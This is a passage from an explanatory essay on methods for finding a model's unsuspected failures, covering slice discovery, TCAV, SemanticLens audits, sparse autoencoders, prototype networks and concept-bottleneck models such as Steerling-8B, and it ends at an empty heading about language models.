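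Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a separate model that embeds images and text in the same space. It groups inputs with similar embeddings, labels and predictions, then suggests a name for each group from phrases that lie close to it, such as "photographs taken in snow". In the developers' tests, Domino identified 36% of 1,235 known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and suggested exactly the right name in 35% of cases.

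These tools avoid the problem of unfaithful maps because they work from the model's actual errors. They can also find failures that a heatmap would represent badly, such as those caused by the colour of a whole image. But they need correct labels to identify errors, and they can only find failures that occur in the data. The flawed tissue network made two validation errors, which are far too few to form a slice. Even a good slice only describes where the model fails and doesn't show what it relied on.

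An experiment by Lapuschkin and colleagues shows what maps can add to performance scores. They compared how well the older classifier and the neural network recognised each of the 20 classes. The largest differences were for classes such as birds, dogs and sheep. The two models performed almost equally well on horses, the class with the source tags, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%, so performance alone gave no reason to suspect that class.

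People still have to make sense of the slices. In 2023, Nari Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people 40 slices from two slice-discovery tools, including Domino, and asked them to work out where an object detector did badly. The tools were somewhat more helpful than a simple baseline, but participants struggled to form a correct hypothesis from a set of pictures. A group of errors can share several features, only one of which may be the cause.

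### From groups to a list of failures

Sorting the maps into groups can greatly reduce how many a person has to read, but the reduction depends on how many groups they examine. Suppose they read five maps from each group and spend 30 seconds on each map. With four groups in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they would read 20,000 maps in 167 hours. With 32 groups per class, as in the analysis of swimming trunks, they would read 160,000 maps in about 1,330 hours. Restricting this finer analysis to the 20 classes with the highest separability scores would take 27 hours, but it could miss failures in the other classes.

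Errors in the maps can also distort the groups. If an attribution method gives an empty corner a score of zero on every film, no group will form around the model's use of empty corners. Maps can also highlight a watermark that the network doesn't use, so pictures with watermarks could form a group that doesn't correspond to any strategy. Delzer and Bender noticed that clear-looking maps did not necessarily cluster well, and that some poor-looking maps clustered very well. They suspect that clustering mainly requires maps to be consistent within a group and different from those outside it. An attribution method that makes the same mistake on similar pictures could meet that requirement.

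A failure that never occurs in the data can't form a group. When a strategy forms a group, someone has to decide whether it is a flaw. The tags were an easy case, but the hurdles in the horse pictures are less clear. Relying on hurdles might be tolerable in software that sorts photographs from riding competitions, but a classifier meant to find horses in fields would need to work without them.

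## Does examining a model's internal components reveal its failures?

Attribution maps and summaries of them start from inputs, which can't all be listed. A network's components are easier to list because there is a fixed number of them. ResNet-50, the image classifier in several of the experiments above, has 2,048 neurons in its last layer before the output. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each would finish in about 17 hours. A detector for a rare hospital tag would be one item on the list, just like a detector for fur, so the rarity of a strategy would matter less.

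But a neuron comes without a description, so someone first has to work out what it responds to.

### Testing for a concept that someone has named

One approach is to start with a concept and test whether the network uses it. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, TCAV, in 2018. The user collects some pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, and some that don't. Software records the network's activations at one layer for both sets and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The direction at right angles to the dividing boundary, $v$, is the concept activation vector. For a picture $x$ with activations $a(x)$, the sensitivity of the class score $f$ to the concept is

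$$S(x) = \nabla_a f(a(x)) \cdot v,$$

the rate at which the score rises as the activations move towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

In the invented radiograph classifier, $f(t,b) = t + (1-t)b$, we can treat $t$ and $b$ as the activations. The vector for "tag" is then $(1, 0)$ and the sensitivity is $1-b$, which is positive on every film except those with maximum evidence of disease. So TCAV reveals the tag even on untagged films, where most attribution methods gave it a score of zero. But it would score the tag equally high in the model $b + 0.001t$, where the tag hardly matters. Dreyer and colleagues point out that sensitivity doesn't fully reflect how much a concept contributes to an output.

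The bigger limitation when searching for failures is that the user has to think of hospital tags and supply pictures of them. TCAV tests only the concepts a user names, so Adebayo and colleagues got no warning of a tag they hadn't tested for. Linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a layer's activations contain some piece of information, have the same limitation.

### How SemanticLens describes every neuron

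SemanticLens works in the opposite order. It describes all the neurons first and then compares the descriptions with what the user expects, so the neurons that match nothing stand out. It comes from Fraunhofer HHI, a research institute in Berlin, and appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in August 2025. The software does three things:

1. For each neuron $k$, it finds the 30 pictures in a dataset that activate the neuron most strongly, and uses a heatmap to crop each picture to the part the neuron responds to.
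2. It runs the crops through CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures to give similar lists of numbers to a picture and a text with the same meaning. The average of the 30 lists is the neuron's description, $\vartheta_k$.
3. It uses an extension of LRP to calculate how much each neuron contributed to the model's outputs.

Someone can then type "watermark" and get the neurons whose descriptions are most similar to that word. For an audit, the user writes a list of valid concepts and a list of spurious ones. The neuron's match with the valid list is

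$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{u \,\in\, \text{valid}} \big[s(u, \vartheta_k) - s(u_0, \vartheta_k)\big],$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $u_0$ is CLIP's output for an empty text. The match with the spurious list works the same way. A neuron with a positive spurious score may indicate a flaw. If neither score is positive, the neuron counts as unexpected and a person should look at it. TCAV has no equivalent of this unexpected group.

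All of this relies on CLIP describing the neurons correctly. Dreyer and colleagues checked this by generating 40 pictures for each possible label and measuring how strongly the neurons responded. A label scores 1 if its pictures activate the neuron more than those of any other label, and 0 if they activate it least. They tested 200 neurons in the last layer of ResNet50v2, a more thoroughly trained version of ResNet-50. When the possible labels were the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, CLIP's labels scored 0.75 on average, compared with 0.06 for random labels.

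With 1,344 finer labels, such as colours, textures and parts of objects, the score fell to 0.45. These are probably closer to what someone searching for spurious signals needs, since a red tint or a coloured patch isn't an ImageNet class. In the earliest layer tested, the finer labels scored 0.53 and random ones 0.51, so the labels there were almost worthless. (The researchers suspect that the list of labels didn't suit the early layers.)

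### Oxen, palm trees and steel drums

When Dreyer and colleagues searched ResNet50v2 for "person", they found one neuron that responds to hijabs and another that responds to dark skin. The network also uses the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums. They also found neurons that respond to watermarks. When they labelled all 2,048 neurons in the last layer, 146 were labelled "dog".

The researchers examined the class "ox" most closely. Some of the neurons that mattered for this class matched none of the labels they had prepared. The pictures that activated these neurons showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. All three are spurious signals in ImageNet, where some pictures of oxen show farmers ploughing a field. This is good evidence for the method, because the unmatched neurons led the researchers to signals that weren't on their list.

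They then tested whether these signals could mislead the network, using generated pictures that contained the signals but no ox. When the generated pictures showed only a person, a palm tree or a cart, pictures of real oxen got the higher "ox" score more than 98% of the time. This fell to 91% when the generated pictures showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of these pictures. Testing each signal separately would therefore have underestimated the problem.

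Dreyer and colleagues also audited 26 other classes, and in every one the network relied partly on spurious or background features. It used snow to recognise shovels and children to recognise screwdrivers. But these results depend on who lists the valid concepts for each class. The list for a red fox included "running through snow", and the list for a pier included "open water view". Those choices are defensible, but someone else could have called both background. Each class also needed its own list of about 15 concepts, so auditing the rest of ImageNet would require 973 more lists.

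An older network, VGG-16, was harder to audit because many of its neurons matched neither list. Some responded to several unrelated things, and others to something abstract, such as a silvery-grey texture. Its decisions were also spread across more neurons. A single neuron contributed up to 60.8% of an "ox" prediction in ResNet50v2 but at most 8.0% in VGG-16. The audit left out neurons that never contributed at least 2.8%, so it may have missed more of what VGG-16 was doing.

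### Removing the flaws from a melanoma detector

The most practical test was on a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma from other skin lesions. Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions to describe the model's neurons, and compared the neurons with the ABCDE rule, a checklist that dermatologists use (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving).

Some neurons matched recognised signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. Others responded to red skin, blue plasters and the scale bars of rulers. The network used red skin and plasters as strong evidence that a lesion was not melanoma. This could be dangerous for a patient who has melanoma and a plaster. Results on the test set would not have revealed the problem, because the set contained no melanomas with plasters or red skin.

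The researchers tried to fix the network in two ways. They removed the neurons they had labelled as spurious, 40 of the 512 in the last layer before the output. Separately, they retrained the network after deleting the affected pictures and pasting artificial rulers, plasters and red tints onto others at random. Both methods slightly improved accuracy on clean pictures. Retraining also made the network much less sensitive to these signals when the researchers added them to clean test pictures, but removing the neurons helped very little.

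The audit correctly identified red skin as a problem, but the 40 neurons accounted for only a small part of it. After their removal, adding a red tint still reduced accuracy on non-melanoma pictures by more than 20%. This is strange, because if the network treats red skin as evidence against melanoma, the tint should have raised its accuracy on these pictures. Perhaps a tint over the whole picture, including the lesion, affects the network differently from red skin around a lesion. Knowing what the neurons responded to would not have let anyone predict the drop in accuracy.

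### Splitting neurons into cleaner parts

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others, and only one occurs at a time. Each neuron then responds to at least two of the concepts, so no concept would have its own entry in a list of neurons.

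A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It is a small network that someone trains on the activations $x$ of one layer of the original model. It approximates them as

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j,$$

where the $d_j$ are learned directions, usually called features, and most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero for any one input. There are often 16 to 64 times as many features as neurons. Training minimises

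$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\Big],$$

which penalises both errors in the reconstruction and the use of many features at once.

Dreyer and colleagues note that SemanticLens could label these features instead of neurons. But the list would be much longer. One autoencoder for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B has about 131,000 features, which would take a person nearly 1,100 hours to read at 30 seconds each. Software could do the labelling, but even a complete list would be of little use if the model didn't use those features.

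### Would another run find the same features?

If these features are the model's real parts, a second autoencoder trained from a different random starting point should find them again. In an encouraging early check, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of random seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a very different result with larger autoencoders of a newer type. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in another, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Two runs shared only 30% of their features in Llama 3 8B, and 42% in Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Features were more consistent across runs with an older type of autoencoder and less consistent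 with larger autoencoders.

Some features that only one run found were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in the other run responded to something unrelated. Anyone who read every feature in the other run would have missed this one.

Combining nine training runs would probably still leave the list of features incomplete. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia and found that about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. The Good–Turing estimate, which applies to features as well as to strategies seen in maps, implies that about 35% of the features in a tenth run would also be new. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations but not an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

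Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the model's output, while the unstable features have little effect individually. Many of the unstable features also seem to describe the same small regions of the activation space in different ways.

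This is a good reply if the goal is to understand a model's usual behaviour, but it is less reassuring for someone searching for rare failures. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features mostly respond to infrequent, superficial patterns in the text, and a hospital tag is such a pattern. A feature that matters on one input in 10,000 will have a small average effect even if it completely changes the output on that input.

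Reproducibility between runs also depends on the amount of training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the similarity between runs with that between random sets of directions. With limited computing power, the reconstruction can appear to have stopped improving while the similarity between runs is still within 1.5% of the random level.

### Random features that score well

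Agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the features are real, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of autoencoder on activations constructed from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others, as in real models. Each autoencoder had the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%.

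Almost all the features they recovered were common. This follows from the training objective, because a feature's effect on the average error depends on how often it is active. Leaving out a feature that occurs once in 100,000 inputs raises the average error by a thousandth as much as leaving out an equally strong one that occurs once in a hundred. An autoencoder may therefore leave a rare strategy off the fixed list of components, even though the list was attractive because a rare strategy would take up as much space on it as a common one.

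Real models have no known features to compare against, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether partly random autoencoders could score as well as fully trained ones. They fixed the feature directions at random values in one version, let each direction move only slightly from its random start in another, and fixed at random the weights that determine when each feature is active in a third. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model.

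| Measure | Fully trained | Directions nearly fixed | Directions fixed | Activation weights fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Success at changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

They also had a language model describe features and then predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with nearly fixed directions. So a plausible description of a feature is weak evidence that the autoencoder learned something the model being studied uses.

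However, the paper's summary that the random versions "match" the trained ones is too strong. The trained autoencoders reproduced significantly more of the variation in all 30 comparisons, and they were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on the table's other two measures.

The version that did best was also less random than it sounds, because its directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. If $r$ is a starting direction and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it, then $0.8r + 0.6u$ is allowed, and its similarity to $u$ is 0.6. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore move every direction a long way towards something meaningful. The version with fixed directions is a stricter test, and it did clearly worse at reproducing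 the activations and changing facts.

Korznikov and colleagues also consider the objection that features might be meaningful in groups even if not individually. When they used five features to detect a concept instead of one, the trained autoencoders were only 3% to 8% ahead of the best random version. In a small check on images, they also compared trained and random autoencoders for CLIP. Some trained features showed clearer concepts, but at two of the four layers many were ambiguous. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict against the method.

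### Failures that no single component shows

Even with reliable components, knowing that one of them represents a tag doesn't show when the tag determines an output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which argues for models built from interpretable components. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and a sparse feature can help reconstruct the activations without affecting the output. SemanticLens partly addresses this by measuring each neuron's contribution, but only on the available pictures.

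Components can also look harmless individually but cause a failure together. The network version of the radiograph classifier, $t + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - t)$, has two neurons. The first, $t$, detects the tag, and an auditor would mark it as spurious. The second responds most strongly to diseased bones on untagged films, so its top pictures would all show diseased bones and an auditor would mark it as valid. But the tag switches the second neuron off, and the top pictures can't show this because they only show what activates a neuron.

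Suppose the hospital removes the tag neuron. A tagged film of a badly diseased bone, with $b = 0.9$, now scores $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.9 - 1) = 0$ instead of 1. The classifier no longer raises false alarms on tagged films, but it misses every case of disease on them. Something similar might explain why removing 40 neurons from the melanoma detector had so little effect, though Dreyer and colleagues didn't test this.

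Engineers can look for such connections using attribution graphs, which trace how components influence each other. But the 2,048 neurons in one layer form about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion groups of three, so nobody can inspect every combination the way they could inspect every neuron.

A single neuron can also have a second role that its description omits. The ImageNet audits describe each neuron using the 30 pictures, out of 50,000, that activate it most strongly (the top 0.06%). For a neuron that responds strongly to dogs and moderately to watermarks, all 30 would probably be pictures of dogs. In another network, Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron that responds to mop-like textures and helps to recognise both mops and Komondors, a breed of dog with a corded white coat. The neuron's response is reasonable evidence for either class, but it could easily help the network to mistake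 one for the other.

Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that SemanticLens depends on how well its labelling model, CLIP, covers the subject and on whether CLIP has picked up spurious correlations. If CLIP had also learned to associate oxen with carts, it might label a cart neuron as a sign of an ox, and the audit would then accept that neuron as valid. Specialised fields may have no suitable labelling model. A climate scientist whose network reads maps of sea temperature would probably have this problem.

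Finally, SemanticLens describes neurons using the user's data. If the user had only unmarked digits, as in the experiment by Linhardt and colleagues, it would still find 30 pictures for a neuron that detects the corner mark, but none would show the mark. Images constructed from scratch to activate the neuron might show it. Dreyer and colleagues decided against such images because they often look unlike anything in the training data. That choice makes sense for describing a network's normal behaviour, but it excludes the pictures most likely to expose this failure.

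## Do models built to be interpretable avoid the problem?

The methods discussed so far start from a finished model and try to recover its strategies. An interpretable model is meant to make its strategies readable by design. Its designer routes every output through something a person can read, such as a set of rules or a library of stored examples, so someone can review all the rules or examples before the model is used. How much this review reveals depends on what the rules or examples contain and how much of the computation happens before the readable part.

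### A rule list that fits on an index card

Rudin's 2018 paper gives a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS.

A reader can find several worrying predictions in the list within a minute. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, but not for a woman of the same age with three prior offences. For someone with three prior offences, the prediction changes from "arrest" to "no arrest" on their 24th birthday. Readers can find these oddities without data, and a rule that applied to one person in a million would be as quick to read as any other. Finding out how often each rule is wrong still requires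 records of what happened to people.

A rule list also needs inputs that people can understand. The invented radiograph classifier would need only two rules, but someone would first have to turn each film into a number for the tag and a number for the bone. Anyone who already thought to measure the tag would hardly need the list to draw attention to it. Rules about single pixels would be unreadable. For images and text, designers therefore usually let a neural network find the features and make only a later step readable.

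### Comparing a picture with stored examples

A prototype network classifies a picture by comparing it with examples from its training data. It might label a bird a sparrow because the bird's beak and wing resemble a sparrow's beak and wing that the network has stored. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2024) traces the standard version to ProtoPNet, a 2019 design by Chaofan Chen, Rudin and others.

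The first layers turn the picture into a coarse grid and describe each cell of the grid by a list of numbers, $z$. Each prototype $p$ is a list of the same length. The network measures how well the picture matches a prototype by its best-matching cell,

$$s_p = \max_z \,\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.69, and a squared distance of 9 gives 0.11. The score for each class is a weighted sum of the similarities.

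Training pulls the prototypes towards cells from pictures of their own class and pushes them away from cells of other classes. Every so often, the software replaces each prototype with the closest cell from a training picture, so that a person can look at it. An earlier design generated an image of each prototype instead, and some of those images were indecipherable.

The network explains each decision by showing the prototypes that contributed most to it. The prototypes are fixed after training, so a reader can also go through all of them.

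### Prototypes for storms and satellite images

In 2022 Barnes and colleagues gave each prototype a grid of location weights, because a storm's position on a weather map matters in a way that a beak's position in a photograph rarely does. They used the network to classify phases of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of storms that moves east across the Indian and Pacific Oceans over several weeks.

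Narayanan and Bergen (2026) went further in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* and gave each input variable, or channel, its own prototypes. Their storm network has 270 prototypes, divided equally among three channels: a satellite measurement that shows storm clouds, and the winds at two heights. For one day that the network correctly assigned to phase 3, the two largest contributions were 2.2 from a cloud pattern over the Indian Ocean on 30 March 2014 and 0.8 from a high-altitude wind pattern over the Pacific. A network with joint prototypes would have had to match the clouds and winds of a single day.

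The network also provides two kinds of global explanation. The first is the table of weights that connect prototypes to classes. When Narayanan and Bergen added a fourth channel of random noise and retrained the network, the noise prototypes got weights near zero. The second is a count of which channels supply the highest-scoring prototypes. In another network, which recognises land use from 13 satellite channels, these prototypes came mostly from infrared channels for water classes and from red and infrared channels for farmland, which makes physical sense in both cases.

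For roads and buildings, the top prototypes came from the red channel and a channel meant for measuring aerosols. Narayanan and Bergen give no physical reason for the aerosol channel, so someone searching for failures might start there. But the count covers only images the network classified correctly, so it doesn't show which channels led to its errors.

A person could read all 520 of the land-use network's prototypes in a little over four hours, at 30 seconds each. That is far better than reading maps of random inputs until a rare strategy turns up.

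### What counts as similar?

A list of prototypes informs readers only to the extent that they can predict what will match each one. In a test with handwritten digits, Narayanan and Bergen listed the prototype that most often scored highest for each digit. For the digit 8, it was a picture of a 2. They suggest that the two shapes are similar, which may be right, but a person who saw the 2 would not have expected it to match an 8.

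The land-use network's grid makes this worse because it divides each image into only two cells by two, so a prototype covers about a quarter of the picture. The reader learns that part of a new image resembles part of an old image of a river, but not whether the network is responding to the river's shape, its brightness or the fields beside it. Attribution maps have the same problem, since they show which part of an image matters to the network but not what about that part matters.

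Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that JPEG compression artefacts, which people barely notice, can distort ProtoPNet's comparisons. Other researchers have tried to correct such comparisons. Narayanan and Bergen describe a prototype network for text and protein sequences whose developers asked people without machine-learning expertise to pick the prototype most like a given sequence. If enough people's choices differed from the network's, the developers changed the prototype by hand.

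User studies of prototype networks have been discouraging. In 2022 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had nearly 1,000 people test four kinds of explanation, including those from ProtoPNet and from a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The explanations made people trust predictions even when these were wrong, and people couldn't reliably use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. People's judgments of which image parts were similar also often differed from the networks' similarity ratings. The participants judged single predictions, so the study doesn't measure how well someone would do with the full list of prototypes, but anyone using that list would face the same mismatch.

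Prototypes can also expose a spurious signal. ProtoPNet's developers reported that some of its prototypes showed the background instead of the bird, and that users needed to remove them. A reader going through the list would see these, and would probably notice a hospital tag just as easily if it had its own prototype. But a network with four prototypes per class and channel may have none for a rare tag, and the tag could still alter the numbers that describe a cell.

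### Knowing which part to blame

O'Loughlin and colleagues recommend interpretable components because of their experience with conventional climate models, which simulate physical processes with separate pieces of code. Component-level understanding means being able to identify the part of a model that causes its behavior, while attribution maps give only statistical understanding.

Their example of a climate model called CESM2 shows how this is useful. The model was too sensitive to warming influences, but the standard comparison simulations hadn't revealed the fault. Zhu and colleagues exposed it when they simulated the last ice age and the model became unstable. Switching back to an older version of the component that handles the tiny droplets and ice particles in clouds removed the instability. Researchers then found and corrected wrong settings for the particle concentrations.

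This failure appeared in an unusual simulation, and the components then helped researchers locate the cause and fix it. Nobody had spotted it beforehand by reading the components. O'Loughlin and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of a climate model interact, so understanding each part isn't enough to understand the whole.

A designer can sometimes rule out a failure without finding it first. Tom Beucler and colleagues built a neural network that imitates storm clouds in a climate model, with layers that force its outputs to conserve energy and water. An unconstrained network violated these conservation laws badly, and far more so in a climate 4°C warmer than the one it was trained on. The constrained network conserves energy and water on every input, including inputs that no dataset contains, which no survey of explanations can guarantee. But this approach only works for failures that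 someone can write down as an equation in advance, which excludes the hospital tag.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of named concepts that every output has to pass through. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020. One part of the network, $\phi$, turns the input $x$ into concept scores $c$, and a second part, $\psi$, turns those into the output:

$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y.$$

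If $\psi$ is a weighted sum, a reader can see how much each concept counts. Unlike TCAV, which tests a finished network for a concept, the bottleneck requires the network to use its concepts.

The weak point is $\phi$, which is still an ordinary neural network. Suppose the radiograph classifier had a bottleneck with one concept, "disease in the bone", and output that concept's score. If $\phi$ learned to compute the score as $t + (1-t)b$, the original flaw would be in $\phi$, before the bottleneck. Someone checking the complete list of concepts would see only "disease in the bone" and find nothing wrong.

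Concepts can also leak, which means that their scores carry information their names don't mention. Take two signs of disease that normally appear together, say swelling and a narrowed joint, and let both equal $b$. If the network adds a small trace of the tag to one of them, so that swelling is $b + 0.1t$, then

$$10 \times \text{swelling} - 10 \times \text{narrowing} = t.$$

The second part of the network can now use the tag, even though no concept is named after it. An attentive reader might wonder why narrowing counts so heavily against disease, but would probably miss this among thousands of concepts.

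### Steerling-8B

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs presented Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model with a very large concept bottleneck. Guide Labs sells interpretable models, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Julius Adebayo, who supervised the project, also led the study of unsuspected hospital tags.

Steerling-8B writes text by filling in blanks in blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Just before choosing a token, it rebuilds its internal state from three parts: 33,732 named concepts, about 101,000 concepts that it learned without names, and a remainder, $\varepsilon$, that neither set captures. The score for a candidate token $y$ is

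$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i^\top W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

Here $k_i$ measures how active named concept $i$ is, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K_i$ is the direction that represents the concept, and $W_y$ holds the output weights for the token. The second sum covers the unnamed concepts in the same way. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can be active at each position.

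The product $K_i^\top W_y$ doesn't depend on the input, so a single table of about 3.4 billion numbers gives the effect of every named concept on every token, in any text the model processes. This table is a global explanation, but only of the last step. It doesn't show when each concept becomes active, which the rest of the network determines.

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

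- *Nativeness*: the concepts take part in computing the output.
- *Agreement*: the explanation predicts how an edit will change the output, to within a stated error.
- *Validity*: training has prepared the model for that kind of edit.
- *Interpretation*: each concept's description matches what the concept encodes.
- *Coverage*: the concepts account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

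They describe this as "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries" and say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. Someone can ask which concepts contributed to a given output and get an exact answer, but the specified queries do not include asking for all the ways the model fails.

Nativeness holds by design. Agreement also holds by design for edits to the concepts in the final step, because the formula is a plain sum. Validity is harder to judge. Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients to measure how much each input token matters, with a blank token as the baseline. This is a better baseline than most, since the model's training included many blanks. But the method also runs the model on mixtures of a blank and a real token, which the training described in the paper doesn't include.

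The evidence that the concepts are interpretable covers a small part of the list. Before training, software created the concepts by having another language model tag millions of passages and then grouping the tags. Nine people looked at the words most associated with 100 of the concepts, and saw a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses and an incoherent or noisy collection in 17%. In a second test, people preferred the software's names to names that other people had written. Neither test checked what Steerling-8B itself had learned to represent. To check this, Madsen and colleagues asked a language model to rate each concept's name against the tokens that the concept promotes, and the average rating was 3.81 out of 5.

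Coverage looks high, at 89% after the final stage of training, but this figure includes the unnamed concepts. That stage also raised the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which should be low, from 1.5 to 2.9.

The model's concept scores may also carry information unrelated to the concepts they are meant to represent, a problem called leakage. Early in training, the software often replaced these scores with the correct labels, partly to prevent leakage. It phased this out during the second stage so that the model would learn to work without labels. The model still had to predict the labels correctly, but its scores could still carry small traces of other information. None of the paper's four measures of interpretability tests for leakage directly.

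Reading the named concepts at 30 seconds each would take 281 hours, and inspecting the unnamed ones another 843. The bigger problem in searching for unsuspected failures is that the named concepts are mostly topics that another model identified in ordinary text, so a strategy nobody anticipated probably has no name on the list. It would have to turn up among the unnamed concepts, in the remainder, or inside a concept with a harmless-sounding name.

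### Equally accurate models with conflicting explanations

Madsen and colleagues also point out that models with nearly identical accuracy can work in different ways, so even perfectly faithful explanations of them can contradict each other. They cite work by Brunet and colleagues in which the same feature counted for an outcome in one model and against it in another.

Interpretable models can have this problem too. Suppose that in one hospital's data, every diseased bone has a tag and no healthy bone does. The rule "disease if there is a tag" and the rule "disease if the bone evidence is above 0.5" could be equally accurate. Both rules are completely transparent, but they rely on different features, and the first will fail at a hospital where tags don't track disease.

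Madsen and colleagues fixed Steerling-8B's list of named concepts and the meaning of "absent" before training. Explanations from different training runs therefore use the same vocabulary, which makes them much easier to compare than the features of separately trained sparse autoencoders. But two runs could still disagree by giving the same concept different weights.

The disagreement can even help someone choose a model. A hospital that can read both rules can pick the one that is based on the bone.

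### The cost in accuracy

Rudin has long disputed the idea that making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy. Narayanan and Bergen's results allow a direct comparison because their networks had the same first layers.

| Task | Standard network | Joint prototypes | Separate prototypes per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic digits | 93.7% | 68.5% | 97.8% |
| Storm phases | 52.5% | 51.5% | 55.3% |
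| Land use | 94.5% | 93.2% | 92.6% |

The digit task favours separate prototypes because the researchers designed it so that the answer depends on the channel. The advantage on storm phases could easily be chance, since the test used only 1,095 daily maps and maps from neighbouring days look alike. Separate prototypes do seem to be less accurate on land use, where the error rate rose from 5.5% to 7.4%, about a third more mistakes.

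An owner can add prototypes to a finished network. When Narayanan and Bergen did this for land use without changing the original layers, accuracy fell to 87.0%. Letting those layers adjust brought it back to 91.7%, but the result was no longer the original network.

Beucler's unconstrained cloud network was the most accurate in the climate it had learned from, but the constrained one did better in the warmer climate. A test on data from the original climate would have shown only that the constraints reduced accuracy.

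Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six other open models of similar size, all from earlier years, scored between 48.2% and 67.3%, and four of them beat it by more than 8 points. The version trained to follow instructions did worse relative to its peers, scoring 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks where they scored between 27.9% and 55.4%. Madsen and colleagues fairly point out that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, but this also means that these comparisons can't isolate the concepts' effect on performance.

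Their experiments with smaller models come closer. They trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power, and concluded that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with model size. However, the concept layer made up about 89% of the smallest models, which hurt their performance and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it probably is.

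They also tried removing the remainder, $\varepsilon$, so that the named and unnamed concepts would fully account for every output. This weakened the model's abilities enough that they put the remainder back.

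## What changes when the model is a large language model?

Steerling-8B is unusual because its designers gave it a layer that people can read. To learn how most large language models fail, people have to study the models' outputs or use post-hoc methods, which have problems that don't arise with image classifiers.

A classifier gives one answer per picture, while a language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then picks a token, usually one with a high score, adds it to the text and starts again. Each choice can have its own attribution map, so a single answer of 2,000 tokens can have 2,000 maps. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take almost 17 hours.

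The prompts are also open-ended. A hospital can expect next year's radiographs to look much like this year's, but people can type anything into a chatbot. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to test. Someone can still draw prompts at random from real use and apply the sampling arithmetic, but the result holds only for that use, which changes whenever people start using the model for something new. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that this open-endedness was one of the original reasons for studying the insides of these models, since years after training, users were discovering problematic behaviour that the developers hadn't known about.

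### Why this token and not that one?

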